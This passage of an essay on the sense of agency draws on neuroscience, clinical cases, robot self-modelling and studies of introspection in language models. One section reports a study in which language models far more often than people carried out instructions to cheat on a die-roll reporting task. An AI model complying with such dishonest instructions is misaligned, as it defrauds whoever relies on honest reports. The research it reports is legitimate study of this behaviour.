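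*Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* describes a public exhibition where visitors controlled the thumb by pressing pads on the floor instead of sensors in their shoes. Of the 596 people who took part, 98% managed to move objects with it within a minute. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* reports that, after a few minutes of training with another robotic finger, people's brains sent a different pattern of signals towards the forearm and hand when they imagined grasping things.

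But the Third Thumb, like Velleman's avatar, moves only when its user moves another part of her body. *Bodily ownership of an independent supernumerary limb* notes that existing limbs also controlled the extra ones in earlier studies. It was therefore unclear whether people could come to feel that an extra limb was part of their body if they could move it independently of their other limbs.

Brain implants like those Kelley describes don't have this limitation. In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man paralysed in all four limbs whose implant recorded activity in his motor cortex, the region that sends commands to the muscles. A computer decoded which hand movement he was trying to make and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it. The experimenters sometimes produced a different movement or showed him misleading visual feedback, and he rated how in control he felt.

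*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, a 2025 study by the same group, reports that activity in his motor cortex after a movement varied with his ratings of control and with whether the feedback matched the movement he attempted. The newer study looks at activity before the movement and adds healthy volunteers who used a system that read brain signals through the scalp. Only one person had the implant, so it is hard to know how typical his experience was. Still, whether the result matches the attempt seems to affect how much control a person feels, even when a computer carries the signal in place of nerves.

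In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) had people move a robotic hand by imagining movements while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. People felt more agency over the hand and more ownership of it when they controlled it better. Having no feeling from the hand didn't seem to reduce their sense of agency, which counts against the view that people need to feel a limb to feel in control of it.

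### Somebody else's arms

*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) tested whether people could feel in control of arms that they weren't moving. The participant wore a smock and stood in front of a mirror with her own arms hidden at her sides. A helper stood behind her, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where hers should be. The helper followed 26 instructions heard through headphones, such as to wave or make an OK sign.

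In the first experiment, 16 participants heard the instructions too and 17 heard nothing. They rated how much they felt they were controlling and willing the movements, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average rating was 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who didn't. In a second experiment, with 137 participants, the average was 2.46 with the right instructions, 1.74 with none and 1.77 with the wrong ones.

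The second experiment also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused. The helper snapped a rubber band against her own wrist before and after the session. All participants responded to the first snap, but only those who had heard the right instructions responded as strongly to the second. Wegner and colleagues suggest that these participants had come to feel some empathy with the arms. However, the strength of a participant's response to the second snap wasn't related to how much control she reported.

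The third experiment, with 123 people, tested Wegner's claim about timing. Participants gave an average rating of 2.55 if they heard each instruction three seconds before the helper did and 1.71 if they heard it three seconds after. Those who made small copies of the movements with their hidden hands gave the highest average, 2.87. Those who heard the instructions but tapped their legs instead averaged 2.32, compared with 1.76 for people who had no warning of the movements. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

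These results partly support Wegner's theory, since participants sent no commands to the arms they were watching. But the higher ratings from those who copied the movements suggest that motor signals also matter. The effect was small, and no group's average reached the middle of the scale. In the third experiment, people who heard the instructions at the same time as the helper, without any added movement, gave an average rating of 2.02, barely above the 1.82 from those who heard nothing.

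The arms belonged to another person, but they were where the participant's own arms should have been, and she couldn't see their owner. So at most she felt somewhat as if she were moving her own arms. This is different from what the woman feels when she asks her colleague to open a window, since she can see him open it.

People who work together can have more than one feeling of agency at once. In *The sense of agency in joint action*, Loehr (2022) gives the example of two people carrying a couch. One of them can feel that she moved her end, that her partner moved the other, and that they moved the couch together. Van der Wel (2015) points out in *Me and we* that both theories have trouble with such cases. The person carrying the couch has no access to her partner's motor signals, so she can't compare them with a prediction, and she knows that she isn't the only cause.

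### Orders and the timing of a tone

In 2018, Emilie Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard studied people who gave or received orders. In their experiments, one person could tell another to give a third person a painful electric shock. To measure agency without asking about it, they used intentional binding, an effect that Haggard and two colleagues had reported in 2002.

In a typical binding experiment, a person watches a fast-moving clock hand and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone follows a quarter of a second later. She then says where the clock hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. People tend to judge that the key press came later than it did and the tone earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. In the early experiments, the gap didn't seem shorter when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, so researchers began to treat a shorter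 perceived gap as a sign of felt agency.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard asked people to estimate directly the gap between a key press and its outcome. People judged it to be longer when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and longer when they gave orders than when they acted themselves. Longer estimates are usually interpreted as a sign of weaker binding and a weaker sense of agency, so an order might leave nobody feeling fully in control of what happens. But the commanders were judging a key press that someone else had made, and binding is generally weaker for actions that people only watch, so their longer estimates may have had little to do with giving orders.

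Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, binding occurs whenever people perceive a link between cause and effect, even when researchers control for intention. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains how this could work. If the brain expects causes and effects to be close together in time, and its timing information is unreliable, it will shift its estimates towards the gap it expects. An involuntary movement could then produce binding too, provided the person thought it caused the tone.

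*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the experiments with involuntary movements were flawed and that later experiments found just as much binding without intended actions. By contrast, *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* gives voluntary action a role in binding, but finds no evidence that binding depends on predictions from the motor command.

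*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), which combines 75 published studies, is the most substantial recent defence of using shifts in perceived time to measure the sense of agency. The shift was modest for the action and large for its outcome, such as a tone. Both shifts were larger when the action was more voluntary. But the shift for the outcome also depended on which sense detected the outcome, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and how long it was delayed.

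The review gives good reason to think that intention plays some part in binding. It also shows why binding alone is a poor measure of agency. Two groups' time estimates may differ because of what they attended to or how unpleasant they found the result. Measures of agency can also conflict, since a person can say she was fully responsible for an action while perceiving a long gap between it and its effect.

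### Handing a task to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, of what people ask for when something else will carry out the task. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more money for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine.

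How people instructed the machine made a large difference to their honesty. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but at most about 16% chose full honesty when they could only set a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, also found more cheating when people trained the machine by choosing examples for it. People did not have to tell the machine to lie in either case.

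The studies didn't measure the sense of agency, so they don't show that people cheated because they felt less in control. People may just have found it easier to choose "profit" than to write down a false number. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from other people.

Köbis and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently. In these experiments, most machines did what the person giving instructions wanted, while many people refused. She therefore had more control over the result with a machine, even though she decided less about how to reach it.

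### Feeling in control and being in control

People can overestimate or underestimate their own control. Nahab et al. (2011) varied how much control 20 volunteers had as they moved their fingers in virtual reality. Some of the volunteers' judgements of their control were too high and others too low.

Success can also make people feel more in control than they are. Charalampaki and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people pressed keys to move a dot to a target. The computer sometimes ignored their commands, which could help them reach the target. When the dot responded after a long delay, people reported more agency if they succeeded, even though the computer had overruled some of their commands. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect when people controlled a system with their brain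 activity. False feedback usually weakened the sense of agency, but could strengthen it when the feedback made a badly controlled movement look better.

People can also control a movement while mistaken about what they are doing. In a 1963 experiment that Wegner and colleagues describe, people put a gloved hand into a box and tried to draw a straight line. A mirror showed them the experimenter's gloved hand instead of their own. When that hand drifted right, they moved their own hand left to correct it, without noticing the trick. They controlled their own hands skilfully but thought they were moving the hand they saw.

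Control depends on whether the movement would have changed if the person's aim had, as with the computer copy in Dennett's story. If a participant in the smock had decided to make a fist, the helper's hand would still have waved, however strongly she felt that she was moving it. In the experiment with the reversed wooden hand, the hand's finger would have stopped if the participant had stopped tapping, even though she didn't feel that the hand was hers.

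Feeling in control is still reasonable evidence of being in control in everyday life. Another person's arms rarely appear where our own should be, so someone who intends to raise an arm and sees it go up is almost always the one raising it. The feeling becomes less reliable when a computer corrects a person's movements without their knowledge, or when an illness affects their brain's ability to recognise those movements as their own.

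## Clinical cases where bodily control breaks down

Illness can take away a person's feeling of where her arm is, her feeling that it is hers, or her feeling that she is moving it, while leaving the others intact. Such cases help show which of these feelings she needs to control the arm.

### Ian Waterman

In the early 1970s Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher's assistant, fell ill with what he thought was flu. In Radiolab's *The Butcher's Assistant* (2010), he recalls starting a slow lawnmower and finding he couldn't keep up with it. The next morning he fell out of bed. He also remembers waking with a hand on his face and not realising it was his own.

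He had lost his sense of touch and his proprioception (the sense of limb position and movement) from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles still worked. His arms and legs moved, but he couldn't direct them.

Waterman taught himself to move again by watching his limbs. To sit up in bed, he checked the position of every part of his body, tucked in his chin, moved his arms forward, tightened his stomach muscles and began to curl. The first time it worked, he was so pleased that he nearly fell out of bed. He learned to walk and to drive a car with hand controls, but he falls over if the lights go out. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he has to think about everything he does, even sitting, and a head cold sends him to bed. Jonathan Cole, the neurophysiologist who has studied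 him since the 1980s, once saw him stumble in Oxford when a pretty girl distracted him.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy claimed that a man who couldn't feel where his arm was would be unable to move it directly, even if he could see it. Howe (2018), in *Proprioceptive Awareness and Practical Unity*, replies that Waterman is a counterexample, because as long as he can see his hand, he can reach, wave and grasp without having to do something else to make it move.

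#### Does he operate his body like a tool?

Hong Yu Wong, whom Howe quotes, compares Waterman to a pilot in a vessel and says that acting with his body is "like remote control". The comparison has some merit, because Waterman has to watch the hand he is moving, while a practised tennis player can forget about her racket and watch the ball.

Howe thinks the likeness involves more than effort. When most people see a glass on their left, they already know how to reach for it. Waterman also has to find his hand, then guide it by its position relative to the glass rather than the glass's position relative to himself. People use the same kind of information to work an arcade claw machine. Howe concludes that proprioception connects what a person sees with what she can do, and that sight lets Waterman act but does not restore this connection.

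Unlike a drone pilot, who moves her drone by moving her thumbs, Waterman doesn't move his hand by moving something else. Looking at his hand tells him where it is but doesn't move it. He isn't quite like Descartes's sailor either, since he could still feel pain in a foot he couldn't locate. That difference may be smaller than it once seemed, because *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* mentions recent findings that his sense of pain is also impaired. When a Radiolab presenter asked if he felt like a mind directing a body, Waterman said he didn't think about it that way. He thought about wanting a cup of tea and what he had to do to get one.

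It seems more accurate to say that Waterman controls his own body using the kind of information that other people use to control tools, though this isn't true of all his movements. Cole, Gallagher and McNeill (2002), in *Gesture following deafferentation*, found that some aspects of his gestures stayed normal but his practical movements did not. They argued that gesture is part of language, not just another kind of hand movement.

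Without sight, he loses most of his knowledge of what his limbs are doing. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that if his hand touches nothing, he appears not to know where it is or whether it is moving. With his eyes shut, he still knows what he is trying to do but can't tell whether he is doing it, much like Davidson's man with the carbon paper.

Other people with a similar loss may not be able to recover as Waterman did. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* describes a woman, GL, who never walked unaided again. She gave up trying because it was so demanding, though she had also lost sensation from her neck muscles, which Waterman had kept. Medical Xpress (2021) describes another woman, Kim, who was born without these senses and may guide her movements by sight without thinking about it. Waterman may therefore have to concentrate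 constantly because he lost proprioception as an adult, and not simply because he lacks it.

### Anarchic hand

The neuroscientist Sergio Della Sala once took a patient, Mrs GP, out to dinner with her family. Her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Later it grabbed the ice cream that her brother was licking. She tried to correct this with her right hand, and the ice cream ended up on the floor. Della Sala (2005) explains in *The anarchic hand* that people with an anarchic hand can't stop such movements, which are smooth and apparently purposeful. They accept that the hand is theirs but deny that they made the movements.

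Mrs GP said that her hand had a mind of its own. Another patient, Mrs GC, hit hers and spoke to it angrily. Something certainly guides a hand that can reach an ice cream, but an anarchic hand mostly reaches for whatever is nearby, whereas a separate agent can want things that are out of sight and travel to get them.

The best evidence for a second agent comes from a patient, MA, whom the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie mentions in *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007). After gripping an examiner's fingers with his left hand, MA couldn't let go, however hard he tried, until the examiner ordered him to, and then he did so at once. Although the hand seemed to obey the examiner instead of MA, it was MA who heard and understood the order. Pacherie suggests that a spoken command may act as an outside trigger, as a nearby object does. If so, MA is the only agent, and other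 people's words can trigger hand movements that he can't produce by intending them.

Mrs GP hadn't given in to temptation either, because she had no wish to eat fish bones. Henden's smoker, by contrast, wants the cigarette and lights it deliberately, against her own judgement. Patients may need considerable self-control to put up with such a hand. They often restrain it from outside, as they might restrain a dog, by sitting on it, putting it in a pocket or holding it with the other hand.

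Anarchic hand is a failure of bodily control in one limb, not a second agent or a lapse of self-control. Kelley's aim condition helps explain the failure because it requires an aim to belong to the individual and not merely to one of her subsystems. Some process in Mrs GP's brain selected the fish bones as something to pick up, but picking them up was not her own aim.

#### The man who ate the apple

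Patients with utilisation behaviour also respond to whatever is in front of them, but without any sense of conflict. During a test, one of Della Sala's patients saw an apple and a knife on the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. He had just finished a meal and thought the apple was the examiner's. When the examiner asked why he was eating it, he answered, "Because it is here."

Pacherie uses the contrast to argue against the comparator model, which holds that people feel they made a movement when it matches their brain's prediction. In both conditions the hand does what the motor system set it to do, so the movement should match the prediction equally well. Yet Mrs GP disowned what her hand did, while the man with the apple treated eating it as his own action. Whether people feel they made a movement therefore seems to depend partly on whether it conflicts with something else they want.

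Della Sala attributes both conditions to damage to the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. In a 1991 experiment, monkeys pressed buttons in a sequence, either following lights or from memory. Their movements were the same, but cells in this area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in a neighbouring region were more active when they followed the lights. Della Sala suggests that damage on one side lets nearby objects trigger the opposite hand's actions, and that damage on both sides produces utilisation behaviour.

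Later cases are harder to explain by damage to a single area. Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, compared three people with anarchic hands and found that they shared almost no damaged area, though all three had probably lost some of the same long-distance connections in the brain. Only two had hands that worked against each other, and only one treated her hand as if it were a person. A doctor who had seen only her might have mistaken a talkative patient's way of coping for a symptom.

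Patients with anarchic hand can usually still move the affected hand voluntarily, but these movements may not feel normal. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues found that one patient had an abnormal sense of agency even for intended movements (*Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*).

### Passivity experiences in schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone or something else is moving their bodies. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a patient who said, "It is my hand and arm which move," but denied controlling them. *Disturbance of Intentionality* quotes another patient, who felt at breakfast as if somebody else's head were there, eating too.

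These patients can often move well. In 1997 Sean Spence and colleagues scanned the brains of patients as they moved a joystick in directions they chose. The patients did the task while feeling that an alien force controlled their movements.

These patients describe themselves as being like Frankfurt's spider when the boy pulls the strings, although nobody else is moving their bodies. If a patient had chosen to push the joystick left, it would presumably have gone left. By that test, she controls her arm and lacks only the feeling that she does. But some patients say that the impulse to move also came from outside. Such a patient could agree that her arm moves as intended but complain that the intention isn't hers. She would then be claiming to be in the position of Professor Plum, whose reasoning neuroscientists manipulate, although no neuroscientists are manipulating hers.

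According to *Sense of agency and its disturbances*, researchers have suggested that the comparator goes wrong in patients with delusions of control, so that their own movements feel like things that happen to them. Pacherie notes that these patients can tickle themselves, which gives the idea some support, since most people can't, apparently because their brains predict the touch. But a bad prediction would only explain why a movement feels strange, not whom the patient blames for it. People with anarchic hands also disown their movements, but they blame the hand rather than an outside agent such as the CIA.

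In *Deficits in Agency in Schizophrenia*, Graham, Waters and colleagues found a disturbed sense of agency in people with schizophrenia generally. Those with passivity symptoms also had disturbances in how they represented their bodies and in their sense of timing. A weak sense of agency therefore probably doesn't fully explain the belief that someone else is in control.

Some patients make the opposite mistake and feel that they control another person's movements. In *Abnormal Sense of Agency in Patients with Schizophrenia*, patients watched another person's hand draw circles. They knew the hand wasn't theirs, but those with hallucinations and delusions reported feeling as if it obeyed their will.

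### Somatoparaphrenia

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients insist that their left arm belongs to somebody else, such as a relative or the doctor. This delusion is called somatoparaphrenia. The arm is usually paralysed, so most of these patients have lost both control of it and the feeling that it is theirs.

Other stroke patients accept a paralysed arm as their own but don't realise it is paralysed. One woman always said she could move her left arm without any problem. When doctors asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result. She apparently had a sense of agency for a movement that hadn't happened.

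The two delusions often occur together, but neither requires the other. Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues (2013), in *What is Mine?*, describe five patients who denied that a limb was theirs but knew that it was paralysed. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, patients who deny only the paralysis recognise the arm as their own and say that they can move it.

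*Have I Been Touched?* reports evidence from two patients against the idea that people disown an arm because they can't feel it. When examiners moved the disowned arm across to the patient's good side, both patients could report touches on it but still denied that it was theirs. Another patient, FB, believed that her left hand was her niece's. She felt touches on it when the examiner announced that he was about to touch her niece's hand, but not when he said he would touch hers.

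Some patients make the opposite mistake and claim an examiner's left hand as their own when it lies beside their left arm. This delusion can affect how they move, not just what they say. When healthy people try to draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to bulge into ovals. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues asked these patients to draw lines with their right hand while the examiner's hand drew circles. The patients' lines were distorted about as much as those of healthy people drawing with both hands.

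The arm still belongs to the patient because it is part of their living body. The feeling of ownership is usually a reliable guide to which limbs belong to a person, but it can be absent for a limb that is theirs or present for one that isn't.

It is hard to tell from these patients whether people can control a limb they disown, because most of the disowned limbs don't move. All five patients Invernizzi and colleagues studied also neglected part of the space around them and, at least mildly, part of their own bodies, so the effects of losing ownership are hard to separate from the effects of neglect.

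### Which experiences control depends on

People can still control a limb without feeling where it is, as Waterman did, and apparently without a sense of agency, as the patients with the joystick did. A feeling of ownership doesn't ensure control, since Mrs GP knew that the hand she couldn't control was hers. A sense of agency doesn't ensure it either, since the woman with the paralysed arm was satisfied that she had moved it. The clinical evidence for control without any feeling of ownership is weaker. The experiment in which people felt less ownership of a hand but moved its fingers just as fast offers some support, but it only reduced the feeling.

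These experiences don't all relate to control in the same way, though. When Waterman lost proprioception, he also lost control of his body. He regained it only by using vision to get the same information, so he loses it again in the dark. The patients with the joystick could move without first finding a substitute for the sense of agency. Controlling a limb requires information about the limb, but it doesn't seem to require feeling that you are the one controlling it. That feeling may still matter in other ways, for instance when people decide what to apologise for.

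### One body, two controllers

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand and receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, a patient shown a picture on the left might say she had seen nothing, while her left hand picked out the matching object. Sperry concluded that each half had its own consciousness.

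A split-brain patient's hands occasionally conflict. One hand may reach for clothes the patient doesn't want to wear. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that patients see this as annoying misbehaviour by a limb and don't report another personality taking over. But in most people the left half of the brain controls speech, so a second controller in the right half, if there were one, would have trouble contradicting these reports.

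In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged Sperry's conclusion with tests of two patients. Both could report, aloud or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of view and roughly where. But they couldn't compare two things on opposite sides of it. The team concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Lukas Volz and others replied that each half of the brain has some control over the arm on its own side, and that the halves can also pass each other cues through the body. For example, if one half turns the eyes towards something, the other can detect the movement.

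Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that control of action seems to stay largely unified, but thought there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether consciousness does. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) argues that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified, whereas *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that the unity is only apparent.

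If Volz is right about cues, two controllers that have learned to cooperate could let a split-brain patient answer with either hand. Coordinated behaviour therefore can't prove that a body has only one controller. It isn't evidence for two either, since a single controller would explain it more simply.

Abby and Brittany Hensel, conjoined twins from Minnesota, show how well two people can coordinate one body. They have separate heads, hearts and spinal cords but share everything below the waist. According to Zientzia.eus' *The most intimate bond*, Abby controls the right arm and leg and Brittany the left. Time's *The Most Intimate Bond* reports that if someone tickles Abby's side, Brittany can't feel it, except along a narrow strip of their back. They get hungry and sleepy at different times. They learned to walk at 15 months, and as adults they drive together, each working the controls on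 her side and both holding the steering wheel.

Each twin apparently both feels and moves her own side, so unlike Waterman, she has both control of it and knowledge of it without observation. They walk the way two people carry a couch, except that neither can let go. Each directly controls her own leg but depends on her sister for the other, so sharing a body hasn't given either twin direct control over all of it.

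The twins also raise a difficulty for the view that each of us is an animal. Tim Campbell and Jeff McMahan argued in 2010 that such twins are two people but only one animal, so at least one of them can't be identical to that animal. Olson's defenders could reply that two hearts and two spinal cords make two overlapping animals. The number of animals matters for reflexive control. If there is only one, it moves both legs, while the two people each move one. If there are two, each has a leg of its own and perhaps a share in the other, which it can't move.

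Most of what is publicly known about how the Hensels move comes from journalists and the twins' family, not from laboratory tests. These accounts don't establish how each twin senses what the other is about to do, or how much each influences the muscles near the body's midline. There is much less doubt that the twins are two agents, since they have different opinions and tastes, and each can speak for herself. If Abby wants to go for a walk and Brittany would rather sit down, Abby can't just move the leg Brittany controls, so she has to persuade her sister to walk.

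## Tests of self-modelling in robots and language models

Waterman could control his limbs only when he had information about where they were. Engineers can study this kind of information in machines by measuring how accurately a robot's software represents its arm, or how often a language model detects that someone else put a word in its answer. These measurements don't show whether the machine experiences anything.

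### Robots that work out their own shape

Most robots move using a mathematical model of their body written by an engineer. If a leg breaks, the model is wrong. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its software initially assumed that the body had eight parts in some flat arrangement, but had no information about how they were connected. The software went through its modelling steps 16 times.

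1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. The software produces 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the readings so far.
3. It searches for the movement whose result the candidates disagree about most, and the robot makes that movement next.

For example, bending a joint might tip one candidate body forwards and another backwards, so bending that joint on the real robot counts against one of them.

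In 30 trials, this procedure found the right arrangement 13 times, while two versions that chose movements at random found it 7 and 8 times. For the walking tests, the team used the trial whose candidates agreed most closely. The software tried out ways of walking in simulation, and the real robot then moved forward, though not always as far as predicted.

The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. The software started again from its best model, keeping the arrangement of the parts but letting their sizes change. Its average error in estimating the length of the damaged leg was 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the versions that moved at random. The software used the new model to find a different gait, and the robot could move forward again.

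Like the comparator model of human movement, the procedure compares predictions with sensor readings. But the robot never had to distinguish its own movements from anything else. If someone had tipped it over during a test, its software would presumably have used the tilt as evidence about its legs.

A survey, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), describes a humanoid robot that does have to make this distinction. It sees several bodies through its camera and identifies its own as the one that moves in response to its commands. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body to reach for things and plan around obstacles. Of these robots, it comes closest to telling its own movements from other events. But moving on command shows only what the robot controls. A second robot wired to receive the same commands would move too, much as the wooden finger moved with the participant's finger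 in Kalckert and Ehrsson's experiment, and the first robot would identify it as its own body.

In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) worked out the axis around which each joint of a real robot arm turns, using camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of the arm's tip. Their model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a standard model that engineers had calibrated. The real arm also relied on feedback from external markers when reaching. Chen and Tan warn that a model can reproduce pictures of a robot well and still be wrong about how the robot's joints work.

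Clear images of the robot can also be hard to get. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) builds on an earlier method that relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds steps to remove noise and pick the robot out of a cluttered scene.

However, a robot can recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that first model their changed bodies from robots that search directly for movements that work. The second approach often depends on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like a simulation of the undamaged one, whereas self-modelling can cope with larger changes. A self-model therefore seems to make control more adaptable.

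### Words the model didn't choose

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Everything it has written becomes part of its input for the next piece. Someone with access to the software can therefore insert a word into the answer, and the model will continue from there.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could distinguish inserted words from their own. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

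That reply alone shows little, since a model could reread the conversation and infer that "bread" was an unlikely answer. Lindsey therefore altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To get a pattern for bread, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then repeated the conversation, adding the pattern while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call "bread" an accident. In one example, it said it had meant the word and began to explain why, then backed away from its explanation.

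The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey also added patterns for unrelated words, to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance. Adding the bread pattern after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect. This result resembles Wegner's claim that people take credit for an action when a matching thought comes just before it. Lindsey had chosen "bread" both times, so the model's answer is poor evidence of who chose the word.

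The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and only when Lindsey added the pattern at certain stages of the model's processing. He used few different prompts, and this situation never arises in training. The simplest explanation he suggests is a mechanism that checks how likely an answer was, given the model's earlier activations. It could do this without giving the model any general ability to examine itself.

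In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. When he injected nothing, the released models almost never reported a thought. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness" and that Anthropic has no results showing that its models are becoming self-aware.

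### Replications and criticisms from 2026

The closest follow-up to the bread experiment, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), used another model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had started the answer. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of between 56% and 99% that someone had. The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the original request with what it stored while reading a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

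The replacement also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen a food, giving it the stored request for haggis could make it wrongly report that someone else had started its answer. The researchers produced this mistake in all eight topics they tried, though the point at which they had to make the replacement varied by topic.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored material as the model's intent. But that material also includes the question, and an answer about haggis would fit a stored request for haggis. The model may therefore be checking the answer against the request rather than against what it was going to say. The bread experiment avoids this problem because nobody had asked about bread.

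The replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering, just before it gave its verdict. So the model seems to make this check only when it reports, whereas the comparator in the human motor system would work during the movement.

G. and Lindsey also found a sign of recognition that doesn't require asking the model anything. Each of five models was more certain of what came next when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested, and in text predictors that hadn't yet been trained to be assistants. It also relied on a different internal process than the models' verbal reports did.

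Models rarely explain correctly what happened when someone tampers with their answers. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as 19 models answered simple questions. When the replacement was "canoe", one model that was asked for the capital of Australia wrote "canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. Models remarked on the odd word in between 1% and 46% of their replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall. One model claimed it had put the odd word in to be playful.

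All 19 models were worse at predicting the text that followed a replacement, so the change affected their internal processing even when they didn't mention it. But Cetoli tested only models small enough to run on one graphics processor, and repeatedly replacing such a common word also garbled their attempts to explain what was wrong.

Larger models do somewhat better. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences. *Prefill awareness*, a summary of the same project by Africa, Souly and colleagues, describes the ability as shallow, inconsistent across models and rarely apparent unless someone asks.

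In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thoughts test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on where they injected it. Neither model ever named the right concept in more than about 14% of coherent replies, and neither reported a thought when none was injected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. The models apparently noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell what.

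One of Lederman and Mahowald's checks gives a good reason not to treat such reports as descriptions of experience. They asked Qwen whether a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. When they injected an unrelated concept at one setting, Qwen said yes 29% of the time.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had seemed able to detect injected thoughts often reported one in these trials too. When "someone altered the text" was added as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

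This criticism is less damaging to the bread experiment. If a model were only detecting that something was unusual, disturbing its activations should make it more likely to disown an inserted word, but adding the pattern that matched the word made Opus 4.1 less likely to disown it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some models compare an answer with something they computed earlier. It isn't evidence that they experience a sense of agency, and it doesn't show that they represent the earlier computation as their own intention.

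### What could count as a language model's body?

A robot has an obvious body to model, but it is less clear what a language model controls directly. Its nearest equivalent to a basic action is producing the next piece of text. It also receives its own text as input, so it can correct mistakes such as naming Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital.

However, text is more like speech than like a limb. A speaker's tongue is part of her, and she reuses it for each word, but the words are not part of her. It is also debatable whether the model alone picks each word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a simple procedure often uses these probabilities to draw one at random. An engineer could treat that procedure as part of the agent or as part of its environment.

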